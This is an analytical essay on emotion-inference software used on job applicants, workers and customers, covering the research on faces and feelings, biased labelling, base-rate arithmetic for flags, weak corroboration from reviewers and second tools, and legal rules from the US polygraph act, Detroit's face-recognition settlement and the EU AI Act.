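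In one of his best-known tests, Ekman read short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with the West, and asked them to show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. American students then watched recordings of nine of the Fore and chose one of six emotion words for each face. They picked the intended word for 73% of the happy faces, 68% of the sad ones, 51% of the angry ones, 46% of the disgusted ones, 27% of the surprised ones and 18% of the fearful ones. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

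The test shows that two distant cultures share some ideas about what a happy or angry face looks like. But the Fore were posing, and the students chose from a short list. Barrett and colleagues judge the evidence that people recognise these emotions to be moderate to strong when people choose from a list, and weak to moderate when they supply their own words. They found no study that measured how people in remote cultures spontaneously move their faces when they feel an emotion.

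Researchers have studied spontaneous expressions in laboratories and cities. Barrett and colleagues cite a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which found that people made the predicted face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives a figure of 35%, but includes partial scowls. At either rate, a tool that looks for scowls would miss most angry people.

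A system that treats scowls as anger would also flag people who are not angry, since people scowl when they are concentrating or confused. How often this happens is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make the predicted face without feeling the emotion. People can also deliberately produce the smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which is supposed to reveal real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 smiled this way in one and 25 of 119 in the other. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighters said they were.

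Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) reached similar results in a later analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, and 23% when they included partial expressions. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

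A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It argues that the link between emotions and facial expressions is strong by the field's standards, up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology and stronger than about three quarters of the effects in earlier meta-analyses.

Both readings of a 0.30 correlation can be right, because it is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected but weak evidence of what one person feels. If scowling and anger both follow a bell curve, someone who scowls more than the typical person has about a 60% chance of also being angrier than the typical person, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An employer who rejects or disciplines people one at a time needs good evidence about each person.

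The dispute may also matter less for job interviews than for emotions in general. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) describes how people suppress, amplify, replace or invent emotional displays to suit their goals or the situation. Followers of Ekman also accept that people do this, and applicants who want a job have good reason to.

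The research also concentrates on six emotions, which don't include enthusiasm. Some others, including jealousy, envy and regret, appear to have no distinctive facial expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that, of 13 kinds of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had a moderately consistent and distinctive facial expression. A vendor that claims to detect enthusiasm would have to produce its own evidence that enthusiasm has a recognisable look or sound.

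### What six million videos add

The best recent evidence that facial expressions follow regular patterns comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), a study by researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley. They used neural networks to analyse 6 million public videos from 144 countries. One model identified 16 kinds of facial expression, and others identified the context, such as a wedding or a sports event. Each expression tended to appear in particular contexts, and 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. For example, expressions that people associate with amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, and those associated with awe were more common in videos of fireworks.

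This makes it hard to argue that facial expressions are arbitrary or that each culture invents its own. But the study used no reports of what anyone in the videos felt. The people who labelled the training clips had no coaching and no definitions, because the aim was to capture how an average person would perceive an expression (Cowen and Prasad, 2021, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*). The result therefore links what observers see in faces to the situations in which those faces appear. People may also perform for a camera, especially in videos they plan to publish.

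A real pattern across millions of videos can still be weak evidence about any one of them. Someone watching fireworks may look awed while worrying about a frightened dog at home. The finding also suggests that tools should use information about what is happening around a person when labeling her expression, but many analyze only her face.

### Asking workers how they felt

Kaur and colleagues compared the readings of a state-of-the-art emotion detector with people's own accounts of how they felt during ordinary work. Fifteen employees of a large technology company, mostly in research roles, spent a day with a webcam on their monitor and the detector running. Its reported accuracy was about 87%. Every half hour, the employees wrote in a diary what they were doing and how they felt. The researchers classified both the readings and the diary entries as positive, negative or neutral, and had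 both for 215 moments.

The tool matched the diary 35.4% of the time. The diary entries were spread fairly evenly over the three categories, so guessing at random would have matched about a third of them. The most common error was classifying a positive feeling as neutral or negative. People tend to look blank or stern at a screen even when their work is going well.

The researchers then tried to improve the match by looking for spikes in each emotion, ignoring the expressions a person wore all day, and counting a stern or blank face as positive if the person was typing a lot and leaning towards the screen. The match rose to 58.6%, which still leaves about four moments in ten wrong. They had worked out the last rule from the same 15 people, so it could be less accurate for others. The study was small and lasted a day, and the diaries were imperfect. Even so, the gap between 87% and 35.4%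 is a good reason to be careful about what the first figure measures.

The next day, participants saw charts of the tool's readings next to their diary entries and judged 183 of the 215 (85%) to be accurate. This figure may overstate the tool's accuracy, because participants rated the labels together with a log of their computer activity, and several had expected the tool to fail. They may also have deferred to a plausible chart, as reviewers in other experiments deferred to a plausible score. An employer that wants to check an emotion label with the person should therefore ask how she felt before showing her the label.

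Vision-language models, a newer kind that takes both images and text, have the same weakness. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested one on people working with a robot. In one study, the model's descriptions of people's emotions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.860 to those of human observers. In another, the average similarity to what the people themselves reported was 0.693. These scores measure how close two descriptions are, so 0.693 does not mean that the model was right 69% of the time. The people in the second study reported their feelings only after handing over an object, and may have misremembered them.

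| System | Against observers | Against people's own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Detector tested by Kaur and colleagues | About 87% accuracy | 35.4% match, or 58.6% with work context |
| Model in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* | 0.860 similarity | 0.693 similarity |
| Prototype by Jaworski and colleagues | 85% agreement | None given |

The rows are not comparable with each other, and the two tests within a row differed in more than the source of the answer. The detector's 87%, for example, was for choosing among eight labels. But in both rows with two figures, the system did better at reproducing an onlooker's impression.

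More powerful models will probably get closer to that impression and may eventually match it. But if the person's face does not show the feeling, a more accurate reading of the face won't detect it. A model that is also given the person's words and recent events has more evidence, so progress on the second inference may depend more on context than on finer measurement of faces.

### Errors that fall on some people more than others

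Lauren Rhue found that emotion-recognition software rated Black NBA players as angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when the Black players were smiling, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. This result is hard to explain by a real difference in mood, since such software should easily distinguish a smile from anger.

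One possible source is the labels. If the people who label training faces see anger more readily in Black faces, a model that accurately reproduces their labels will reproduce this bias and still score well on a test with similar labels. Google reported that its model for the video study performed consistently across demographic groups, but its test set had similar labels. The test could show whether the model agreed with observers equally well for every group, but not whether the observers had been fair.

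In the workplace study by Kaur and colleagues, the tool detected a background of "sadness" through most of the day in all nine women but only a minority of the six men. The researchers considered this consistent with earlier work on how men and women express emotion, but it could equally mean that the software classifies women's faces as sad when they are concentrating. An employer who saw only the readings might wrongly conclude that its female staff were unhappy or lacked resilience.

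*Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), by Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan, summarises interviews with 14 American job seekers. They feared, for example, that a system would expect women to smile more and mark down those who did not. They also described having to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural. This is a problem for accuracy as well as for applicants, because once people know that a tool rewards smiling, its scores partly reflect how well they have guessed its rules. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

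### What employers are using

Emotion inference products now use workers' faces, voices, vital signs and messages. The Decoder's article summarises a report in The Atlantic by Ellen Cushing, who ran the MorphCast service during a meeting with her boss. It analysed her face and generally labelled her "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents' voices. Burger King is testing a headset chatbot called Patty that rates how friendly employees are to customers, and the furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness. Other products measure the sentiment of internal messages.

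The company Imentiv markets emotional analysis of job candidates. The American Civil Liberties Union has alleged that the software company Intuit and the screening platform HireVue denied a promotion to a deaf employee, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims. Speech recognition errors could harm a deaf applicant even if the software did not infer emotions, so the case is better evidence about automated interviews in general than about emotion inference.

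It is hard to tell how many employers let such outputs affect decisions about people. Market forecasts don't help. The Atlantic cited one of $9 billion in sales by 2030, while Andalibi's article includes one of $446.6 billion by 2032, so the two must cover very different things. MorphCast moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the EU banned most emotion inference at work, which suggests it expects its customers to be outside the EU.

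### The vendors' best case

Andalibi describes an analysis of public information from 229 companies that sell emotion AI for employment. The companies say it can make hiring unbiased, match people to jobs better, reveal who applicants "truly are", and improve both performance and well-being. The evidence above does not support the claim that it can reveal who applicants truly are. In a survey of 395 American adults, a third saw no benefit to themselves in hypothetical uses at work, and those who did see one had serious concerns about privacy and their own well-being.

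A more modest argument for using emotion inference software in interviews is harder to dismiss. Interviewers already react to faces and voices, and on a video call they have little else to observe. They do this inconsistently, without keeping a record, and quite possibly no more accurately than the software. Jaworski and colleagues suggest that a tool could apply the same measurements to everyone and flag moments for the interviewer to review. The interviewer could then replay those moments and disagree with the tool's assessment.

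Consistency helps only if the measurement is sound. A tired interviewer might misjudge applicants, but they could avoid her mistake by applying to another employer. A tool that misclassifies a level voice as boredom will repeat the error every time, at every employer that buys it.

Vendors could make a better case for their tools if they stopped claiming to read feelings. A hotel needs a receptionist who seems welcoming, whether or not they feel enthusiastic. Guests judge this as observers, so agreement with observers is a sensible test, and the tool doesn't have to infer what the receptionist feels. Burger King, for example, is interested in how friendly its staff sound to customers.

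The tool would then have to report something like "smiled rarely and spoke in a level tone" instead of "low enthusiasm". The hotel would still need evidence that people who speak that way to a webcam also do so with guests. The judo winners give some reason to doubt this, because they smiled mainly when they had an audience, and an applicant records her answers alone.

### What a proper test would involve

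To validate the tool for the hotel's use, someone would have to test each inference it relies on, with people like the hotel's applicants and the equipment they use at home. To test the first inference, trained coders could mark the movements in a sample of real recordings without seeing the software's results. Recording the same people twice, on different days and devices, would also help, because a label that changes between recordings does not describe a lasting quality.

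For the second, participants would report how they felt shortly after each question, before seeing any output, and several observers would rate them separately. The results should include how often the tool reports an emotion when the person reports none and how often it misses one. They should also be broken down by race, sex, accent and disability, with enough people in each group to tell a real difference from chance.

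The third needs data on what happened after hiring. The vendor would have to score applicants without showing recruiters the scores, so that the hotels hired some people the tool would have rejected. Supervisors, who also would not have seen the scores, would later rate the work of those hired. The tool would also have to give the employer information it doesn't already get from a reference or a structured interview.

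Most employers could not run such a study alone. It would need about 85 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the scores and later performance, and about 783 for a correlation of 0.1. A vendor could pool its customers' results, but would have to repeat at least part of the work after replacing the model. An employer that relies on a general-purpose language model may not know when the provider has changed it.

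Jaworski and colleagues agree that fully representative evidence would require real candidates in real recruitment. Their project stopped exploring recruitment because of legal and ethical objections to testing under near-realistic conditions. Withholding the scores from recruiters would remove the risk that someone is denied a job because of an untested label, but applicants might still feel unable to refuse to take part. A hotel that asks a vendor for this kind of evidence may therefore find that nobody has collected it.

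## Whether an emotion inference can stand without corroborating evidence

The hotel probably has no validation study, so the operations manager must judge how strongly the "low enthusiasm" label suggests that this applicant is disengaged. That depends on what share of applicants are disengaged, how often the tool flags them, and how often it flags everyone else.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10% of them are disengaged. The tool flags 70% of the disengaged applicants and 30% of the rest:

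- 100 applicants are disengaged, and the tool flags 70 of them.
- 900 applicants are not disengaged, and the tool flags 270 of them.
- Of the 340 flagged applicants, 70 are disengaged, and 70 ÷ 340 is about 21%.

A vendor could truthfully call this tool 70% accurate, yet nearly four in five of the people it flags are not disengaged.

Other evidence is easier to add if we work in odds. Before the tool runs, the odds that an applicant is disengaged are 100 to 900, or 0.111. A flag is 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33 times as likely for a disengaged applicant as for any other, a figure called the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.259, which convert to a probability of 0.259 ÷ 1.259, or 21% again.

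Suppose a former manager writes that the applicant often ignored guests. If half of disengaged applicants would get a reference like this, but only a tenth of the others, the reference has a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds rise to 0.259 × 5 = 1.296, and the probability to 1.296 ÷ 2.296, or 56%.

Even then, 62 applicants would have both a flag and a bad reference, and the hotel would be wrong about 27 of them. The bad reference would also raise the probability more than the flag does, from 10% to 36% on its own. If a flagged applicant's reference contains no such complaint, the probability falls to 13%, close to the original 10%.

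Without other evidence, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of 81 to be right 90% of the time. The tool could achieve that by flagging 81% of disengaged applicants and only 1% of everyone else. A flag's accuracy also depends on who applies. If 30% of applicants were disengaged, the original flag would be right half the time, but a vendor cannot know what share of each customer's applicants is disengaged.

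### Evidence that repeats the tool's mistake

The manager can multiply the two ratios only if flagged and unflagged applicants are equally likely to have a bad reference, both among disengaged applicants and among engaged ones. This may not hold if some applicants naturally speak in a level voice, because the tool may call such an applicant unenthusiastic and a former manager may call her "a bit flat" for the same reason. A reference that describes what she did is less likely to have this problem than one that describes her manner.

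A recruiter who watches the recording after seeing the label mostly repeats the inference. Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022), in *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, showed Japanese students a 30-second video twice, the second time with a deliberately biased AI emotion score. In one experiment, 36 students watched a cheerful young man talk about a race. Those who then saw scores that made him look neutral rated him less positively than before. The ratings covered his feelings as well as his words and actions, which were identical in both viewings. The samples were small, and in another experiment, with a video of an angry politician, the change between viewings was not statistically significant.

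Watching the recording before seeing the label is better, but the reviewer's judgement may still not be independent of the tool. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People changed their answer about 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them, compared with 4% when they saw nobody else's answer. The AI was biased towards "sad", and over the session the share of "sad" among people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's, rose from about 50% to 61%. The faces appeared for only half a second, so a recruiter with a ten-minute recording may be influenced less, but one who has used a biased tool for months could have learned its bias.

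The reviewer hears the same audio the tool processed, so a bad microphone can distort both her judgment and the tool's output. She may find a reason to discard the emotion label, but her agreement with it is very weak corroboration.

A second emotion tool run on the same clip is weak corroboration if it tends to make the same errors as the first. If the two tools had the same error rates and their errors were independent, a second flag would raise the probability that the inference is correct from 21% to 38%. If the second tool always agreed with the first, the probability would stay at 21%. Real tools probably fall somewhere between. If two facial tools both mistake concentration for disgust, they will agree and be wrong. The tool in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) made that mistake in 62.5% of the few moments when users said they were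 attentive.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among AI models choosing the better of two written answers. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The paper estimates the effective number of independent judges as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. The task did not involve emotion, so the figure for emotion tools could be higher or lower.

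A more accurate second tool may not provide better corroboration, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Models can also agree often when no answer is clearly right. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), language models agreed with one another on 59 to 69% of the emotions in four sets of dialogue, although human annotators did not clearly agree on a label for many of the lines.

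The hotel has better places to look, provided it keeps the label away from them:

| Source | What it could add | How the label could contaminate it |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | How she handles a mock check-in with an impatient guest | The person marking it has seen the label |
| Record of conduct | Attendance or guest complaints from her last job | The hotel searches for faults only in flagged applicants' records |
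| Witness | What a former manager saw her do | The hotel asks, "Did you find her unenthusiastic too?" |
| Her own account | That she was ill, or that she has doubts about the job | She gives it after hearing what the tool found, and tries to please |

### When the label is right but irrelevant

Even if the manager confirms the inferred emotion, it may not matter to the decision. Suppose a tool labels an applicant for a receptionist job "nervous" and she agrees that she was. *Shake and Fake* points out that many applicants are anxious because an interview is a high-stakes evaluation by strangers. Receptionists don't face such an evaluation every time a guest arrives, so her nervousness in the interview may not predict how she would do the job.

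Anxious people tend to perform slightly worse in interviews, with a correlation of about −0.19 across studies. But interview performance is different from job performance. *To Fake or Not to Fake* warns that anxiety could stop well-qualified candidates from showing what they can do and get them screened out early. This would harm some people more than others. Participants in *Anxiety During Employment-Seeking for Autistic Adults* described anxiety that harmed their performance at every stage of looking for work.

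A body sensor may not detect the part of anxiety that affects the interview. In *A Comparison of Conventional and Technology-Mediated Selection Interviews*, people who reported more anxiety performed worse in most parts of the interview, but heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, was unrelated to performance.

The gap is wider when an organisation treats nervousness as a sign of wrongdoing. An employee at a disciplinary meeting may be nervous because she stole from the till, or because she is innocent and fears nobody will believe her. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 2% of people claiming a benefit are committing fraud, and that 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 60% of the honest ones are nervous when an official questions them. Among 1,000 claimants, 16 of the 20 fraudulent ones and 588 of the 980 honest ones would be nervous. Even a tool that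 detected nervousness perfectly would therefore raise the probability that a nervous claimant is committing fraud only from 2% to 2.6%, and better sensors could not improve on that.

### Whether corroboration makes the label redundant

Corroborating an emotion inference doesn't show that the emotion is relevant to the decision. If the hotel applicant says the recorded questions bored her, she corroborates the inference that she was disengaged that day, but the hotel still doesn't know how she would treat guests. If two former managers describe her ignoring guests, the hotel has evidence about the job itself and no longer needs to know how she felt.

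Suppose software labels a call-centre agent "angry" during a call, and her manager reads the transcript to decide whether to discipline her. If she swore at the customer, the transcript is proof of misconduct, whatever she felt. If she was polite, she may well have been angry, but she controlled it, which is what her employer pays her to do. The label might have helped the manager find the call, but it should have no part in the disciplinary decision.

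The hotel can test whether its decision depends on the emotion label by deleting the label and deciding again. The label was unnecessary if the decision stays the same; otherwise the decision depended on the label, and the hotel has to defend using it.

Someone could object that this is unfair to any evidence that tips a balance. In the earlier example, the reference took the probability to 36% and the flag took it past half, and evidence normally accumulates this way. But the second step assumes that the flag's likelihood ratio is 2.33 for people like this applicant. If the tool also flags 70% of engaged applicants with her accent, the ratio for her is 1, and the probability stays at 36%. The hotel has not measured the strength of the reference either, but the reference describes particular events, so the applicant can dispute them and the hotel can ask someone else who was there.

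### Three rules that demand more than the machine's result

Lawmakers and courts have dealt with other weak signals, and their rules differ mainly in what they accept as corroboration.

A polygraph test resembles emotion inference because an examiner infers that someone is lying from bodily responses such as breathing and sweating. The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most lie-detector tests in private employment. An employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a polygraph test, "but no other type of lie detector test", according to the federal regulations on the eCFR website. Under the statute's section *Restrictions on use of exemptions*, published by Justia, the employer may not then dismiss or discipline the employee because of the polygraph chart "without additional supporting evidence".

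The regulations in the eCFR's *Restrictions on Polygraph Usage Under Exemptions* accept two main kinds of supporting evidence. One is evidence that the employee had access to the missing property, together with evidence that gives the employer a reasonable suspicion of her. The other is any admission or statement she makes before, during or after the polygraph test.

There are two easy ways around the rule. First, the statute lets the employer reuse the evidence that justified the test, so the employer can have the required corroboration before a lawful test begins. The rule still stops an employer from testing the whole staff and firing whoever fails, but it does not require any new evidence to support the result. Second, the test can prompt a statement that the employer then uses as corroboration. An employee who hears that she has failed may say, "I suppose I could have miscounted," and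 the employer can argue that this is a supporting statement. An admission is much stronger if it includes a fact that only the thief would know, but the regulations do not require one.

A looser rule covers certain security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs. They may use the chart as "one basis" for a decision if they also have another genuine reason, with evidence for it. That reason need not suggest that the person lied. A firm could therefore reject an applicant mainly because of the chart and cite limited experience as the other reason.

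The act provides procedural protections that a hotel applicant may not have. The employer must interview the person about the results before acting on them, and give her the questions, the charts and the examiner's written conclusions. The examiner may not recommend whether to employ her.

Detroit's rule for face recognition followed an arrest in which the police counted the same evidence twice. In 2018 someone stole several watches from a shop. Police sent a blurry still from its security video for a face-recognition search, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. They put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who identified him. But the contractor had not been at the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the same video, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams.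 Police arrested him in front of his daughters in January 2020 and held him for thirty hours. Williams had been driving home from work, outside the city, at the time of the theft, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the detective never checked where he had been.

The city settled in June 2024. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) bars police from arresting someone based only on a match and a lineup identification. They also need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as DNA, phone data, a timeline or eyewitness testimony. Police must have independent evidence before they hold a photo lineup as well. The ACLU (2024) calls a lineup without it "rigged", because a computer has already picked someone who looks like the culprit. Only witnesses who saw the suspect in person may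 take part. The officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the match.

An officer could still satisfy the rule with evidence that is independent but weak. The form lists items such as witness statements, then provides three blank boxes marked "Other", and the rule sets no minimum strength. An officer might write that the suspect lives near the shop, which would be true of thousands of people. Senior officers must approve the arrest, but they may approve a weak reason. In its statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department emphasised the "three independent sign offs" it had introduced after Williams's arrest, but three people can all approve the same bad photo.

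The settlement makes it riskier for police to evade the policy. Breaking it is major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal. Prosecutors receive the face-recognition report in every case that leads to charges. The police also had to audit arrests back to 2017, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Officers must also attach a warning that any match will be false if the culprit's photo is not in the database. Emotion tools with a fixed list of labels have the same limitation. If the list doesn't include "ill" or "listening carefully", the tool will give an ill or attentive applicant some other label.

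The two-person check on remote biometric matches, in Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, is the weakest of the three as a corroboration rule. The text published by the European Commission requires two people to confirm a match but doesn't require new evidence, so both may compare the same two photos. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage of the act published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that one of the two can be the system's operator and that automatic logs of their checks could be sufficient, though two quick clicks would create such a log. If each person would catch half of the wrong matches, a quarter get through when the two work independently, but half get through when the second always copies the first. EU or national law can also waive the check as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work.

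Two careful reviewers can check a face match against details such as a scar or the shape of an ear. With a label like "low enthusiasm", they can only report that the applicant also looks unenthusiastic to them. Of the three models, the hotel should therefore copy Detroit's, which depends on where the evidence came from. The hotel could require the recruiter to obtain and write down evidence about the applicant's conduct from someone who has seen neither the label nor the recording.

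### Four positions on using the label

Employers, regulators and critics could take four positions on the use of emotion inferences: a validated inference can support a decision, an inference can be one factor among several, it can only prompt an inquiry, or nobody should use it at all.

Validating a weak tool measures its error rates but does not lower them. In the opening example, the hotel already knew the 70% and 30% figures, and the flag was still wrong about 79% of the people it marked. A validated tool could stand alone only if its validation study found a very high likelihood ratio, covered people like this applicant, and tested whether the tool's results are linked to how employees behave at work. The research on faces and feelings makes such a result seem unlikely for enthusiasm.

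The argument for using the label as one factor is stronger in recruitment than it first appears. An employer doesn't need to be sure about any applicant, because it will have to reject most of them anyway. In the example, a hotel that rejected everyone with a flag would cut the share of disengaged people in its pool from 10% to 4.5% (30 of 660), but it would also reject 270 engaged applicants. Employers routinely rely on other weak predictors, such as gaps in a CV.

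This benefit exists only if the error rates are real and disengagement in a recording predicts poor work. Without evidence of both, the hotel cannot tell how much weight to give the label, and a recruiter who has seen it may count it twice. The argument also fails for discipline, because a manager who warns an employee is claiming that this employee did something wrong, and showing that the label improves staff quality on average does not support that claim. The same is true when an insurer or benefits agency accuses a customer of fraud.

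Using the emotion label only to prompt an inquiry avoids most of these problems, because the outcome then depends on what the inquiry finds. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for Williams, described this approach to face recognition in Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024). He said the police can take a lead and then "do old-fashioned police work" to see whether there is any reason to suspect the person.

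An inquiry can do harm too. In the example, 270 of the 340 inquiries would concern people who were actually engaged. This does little harm if the hotel only phones a referee, but a benefits agency that stops payments while it investigates has already imposed a penalty. Selective inquiries can also create differences between groups. Suppose a close check finds some reason to reject 10% of any group of applicants, and the hotel checks only flagged files. If the tool flags 20% of native English speakers and 40% of everyone else, the hotel will reject 2% of the first group and 4% of the second, even though the groups are equally good and independent evidence supports each rejection. To avoid this, the hotel would have to make the same check on every applicant it is seriously considering, and then it wouldn't need the flag.

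A complete ban is the hardest of these rules to evade, and in recruitment employers would lose little, since they can ask for references and work samples without an emotion label to prompt them. A ban on every use would do more harm elsewhere. For example, it would stop a bank from offering to put a caller through to a person when a tool flags distress in her voice. That offer may help her if the tool is right, and wastes a minute if it is wrong.

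There is little justification for using an emotion inference to reject an applicant, discipline a worker or refuse someone a service, rather than only to open an inquiry. The employer would need supporting evidence that almost no vendor appears to have, and an employer with good evidence of conduct can decide without the emotion label. An inquiry is defensible if it places little burden on the person and can clear them, and if the organisation makes the same inquiry about a random sample of unflagged people to test whether the flags are informative.

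### Interviewers judge demeanour too

Employers can reply that this is a double standard. Interviewers have long rejected people for seeming bored, shifty or cold, usually without corroboration and often without realizing it. If the law stops a hotel from using the software, its recruiter may go back to relying on her own impression of the applicant's face, which no one can audit.

Older evidence suggests that people read facial expressions somewhat better than software, but not well. *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (2021) reports a comparison by Dupré and colleagues in which eight commercial products classified expressions with 48 to 62% accuracy and human observers reached 72.5%. Newer systems may have closed that gap. The comparison tested only how well expressions were classified, so it does not show that either people or software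 can identify good receptionists.

Employers already have a better remedy for poor human judgement in the structured interview, where every candidate typically gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer marks the answers against a standard. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, combined results from 86,311 people and found that how well an interview predicts performance depends partly on its content and structure. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) note that three major meta-analyses all found structured interviews more valid than unstructured ones. Structured interviews give the hotel the consistency that vendors promise, and they assess what applicants say they would do for a guest.

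A live interviewer can also test her impression. If an applicant seems unenthusiastic, she can ask what interests him about the job, and his answer may change her mind. A tool that scores a finished recording can't ask follow-up questions. But if the interviewer doesn't ask either, her uncorroborated hunch is no better a reason to reject him than the tool's label.

The hotel can therefore apply one rule to both. If a recruiter writes "seemed unenthusiastic" on an applicant's form, she should have to identify something the applicant did or said that bears on the job. If she cannot, the hotel should disregard the remark. Where the job really requires a warm manner, as reception work may, the hotel can give every shortlisted applicant the same mock check-in and have their treatment of the guest marked by someone who has seen neither the recording nor the recruiter's notes.

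## What the rules allow in recruitment, discipline and access to services

EU law bans the tool that produced the "low enthusiasm" label, so a hotel recruiter there should not have to decide how much weight to give it. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The UK and the United States have no general ban of this kind, and a bank in the EU may still use similar software on its customers.

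### Recruitment in the EU

In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explained how it interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Commission counts job candidates and people on probation as part of the workplace, so the ban protects the hotel's applicant before she has a job. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the ban as applying from recruitment to dismissal.

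An employer's good intentions do not exempt it from the EU AI Act's limits on emotion recognition. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) considers a hypothetical consultancy that interviews remote applicants by video and wants to use software that reads faces and voices for enthusiasm, confidence or stress. The firm hopes the software will reduce interviewers' bias and inform colleagues in other time zones who missed the interview. The blog's lawyers find no exemption that would allow its use.

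Human review doesn't make the tool lawful either. Article 22 of the GDPR regulates decisions, so it doesn't apply when a recruiter really makes the decision. But Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act regulates the inference, so the hotel breaks the law when it uses the tool to label the applicant, even if the recruiter ignores the label, watches the recording and offers her the job. Corroborating evidence doesn't change this. If two former managers say she ignored guests, the hotel can reject her for that, but it still may not use the tool. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

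Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission takes that condition from the act's definition of an emotion recognition system in Article 3(39). Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that faces, voices, body postures and ways of typing can all supply biometric data, but written text does not. The hotel could therefore give a language model a transcript of the applicant's answers and ask how keen she sounds. She might get the same label and the same red score without the hotel breaching the ban. The transcript tool would still be a high-risk recruitment system, and a solely automated rejection would still fall under Article 22.

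Treating facial expressions differently from words is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, since nothing suggests that software reliably infers enthusiasm from words. Privacy is a better justification, because an applicant chooses her words more deliberately than her expressions, so a tool that reads her face collects information she didn't mean to give.

The AI Act's definition of biometric data is also wider than the GDPR's, which covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The Commission applies the wider definition to the ban. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that Recital 14 of the AI Act ties the term to its meaning in the GDPR. If a court followed that recital closely, a tool that analyses an applicant's voice but cannot identify her might escape the ban. A court seems unlikely to read the recital that way, because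 doing so would exempt many of the tools lawmakers had in mind.

The Commission also separates observing an expression from inferring a feeling. Software may report that a candidate is smiling, but not that she is happy. The hotel's vendor could therefore replace "low enthusiasm" with "smiled twice in ten minutes", and the recruiter could lawfully draw her own conclusion, because the act doesn't stop people from guessing each other's feelings. This helps the applicant if the recruiter treats the observation as something to check, but not if she rejects everyone who smiled fewer than five times. Wolters Kluwer warns that vendors may use the distinction as a loophole, by describing a system that infers moods as one that detects smiles.

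The hardest dispute is over whether the ban in Article 5(1)(f) covers intentions, as when a tool predicts from a candidate's face that she will resign within a year. The act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban appears to leave intentions out. Wolters Kluwer argues for a broad reading that includes them, as does the Dutch data protection authority. The Commission says that an attitude counts as an emotion, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by relabelling emotions as attitudes, but it does not define intentions.

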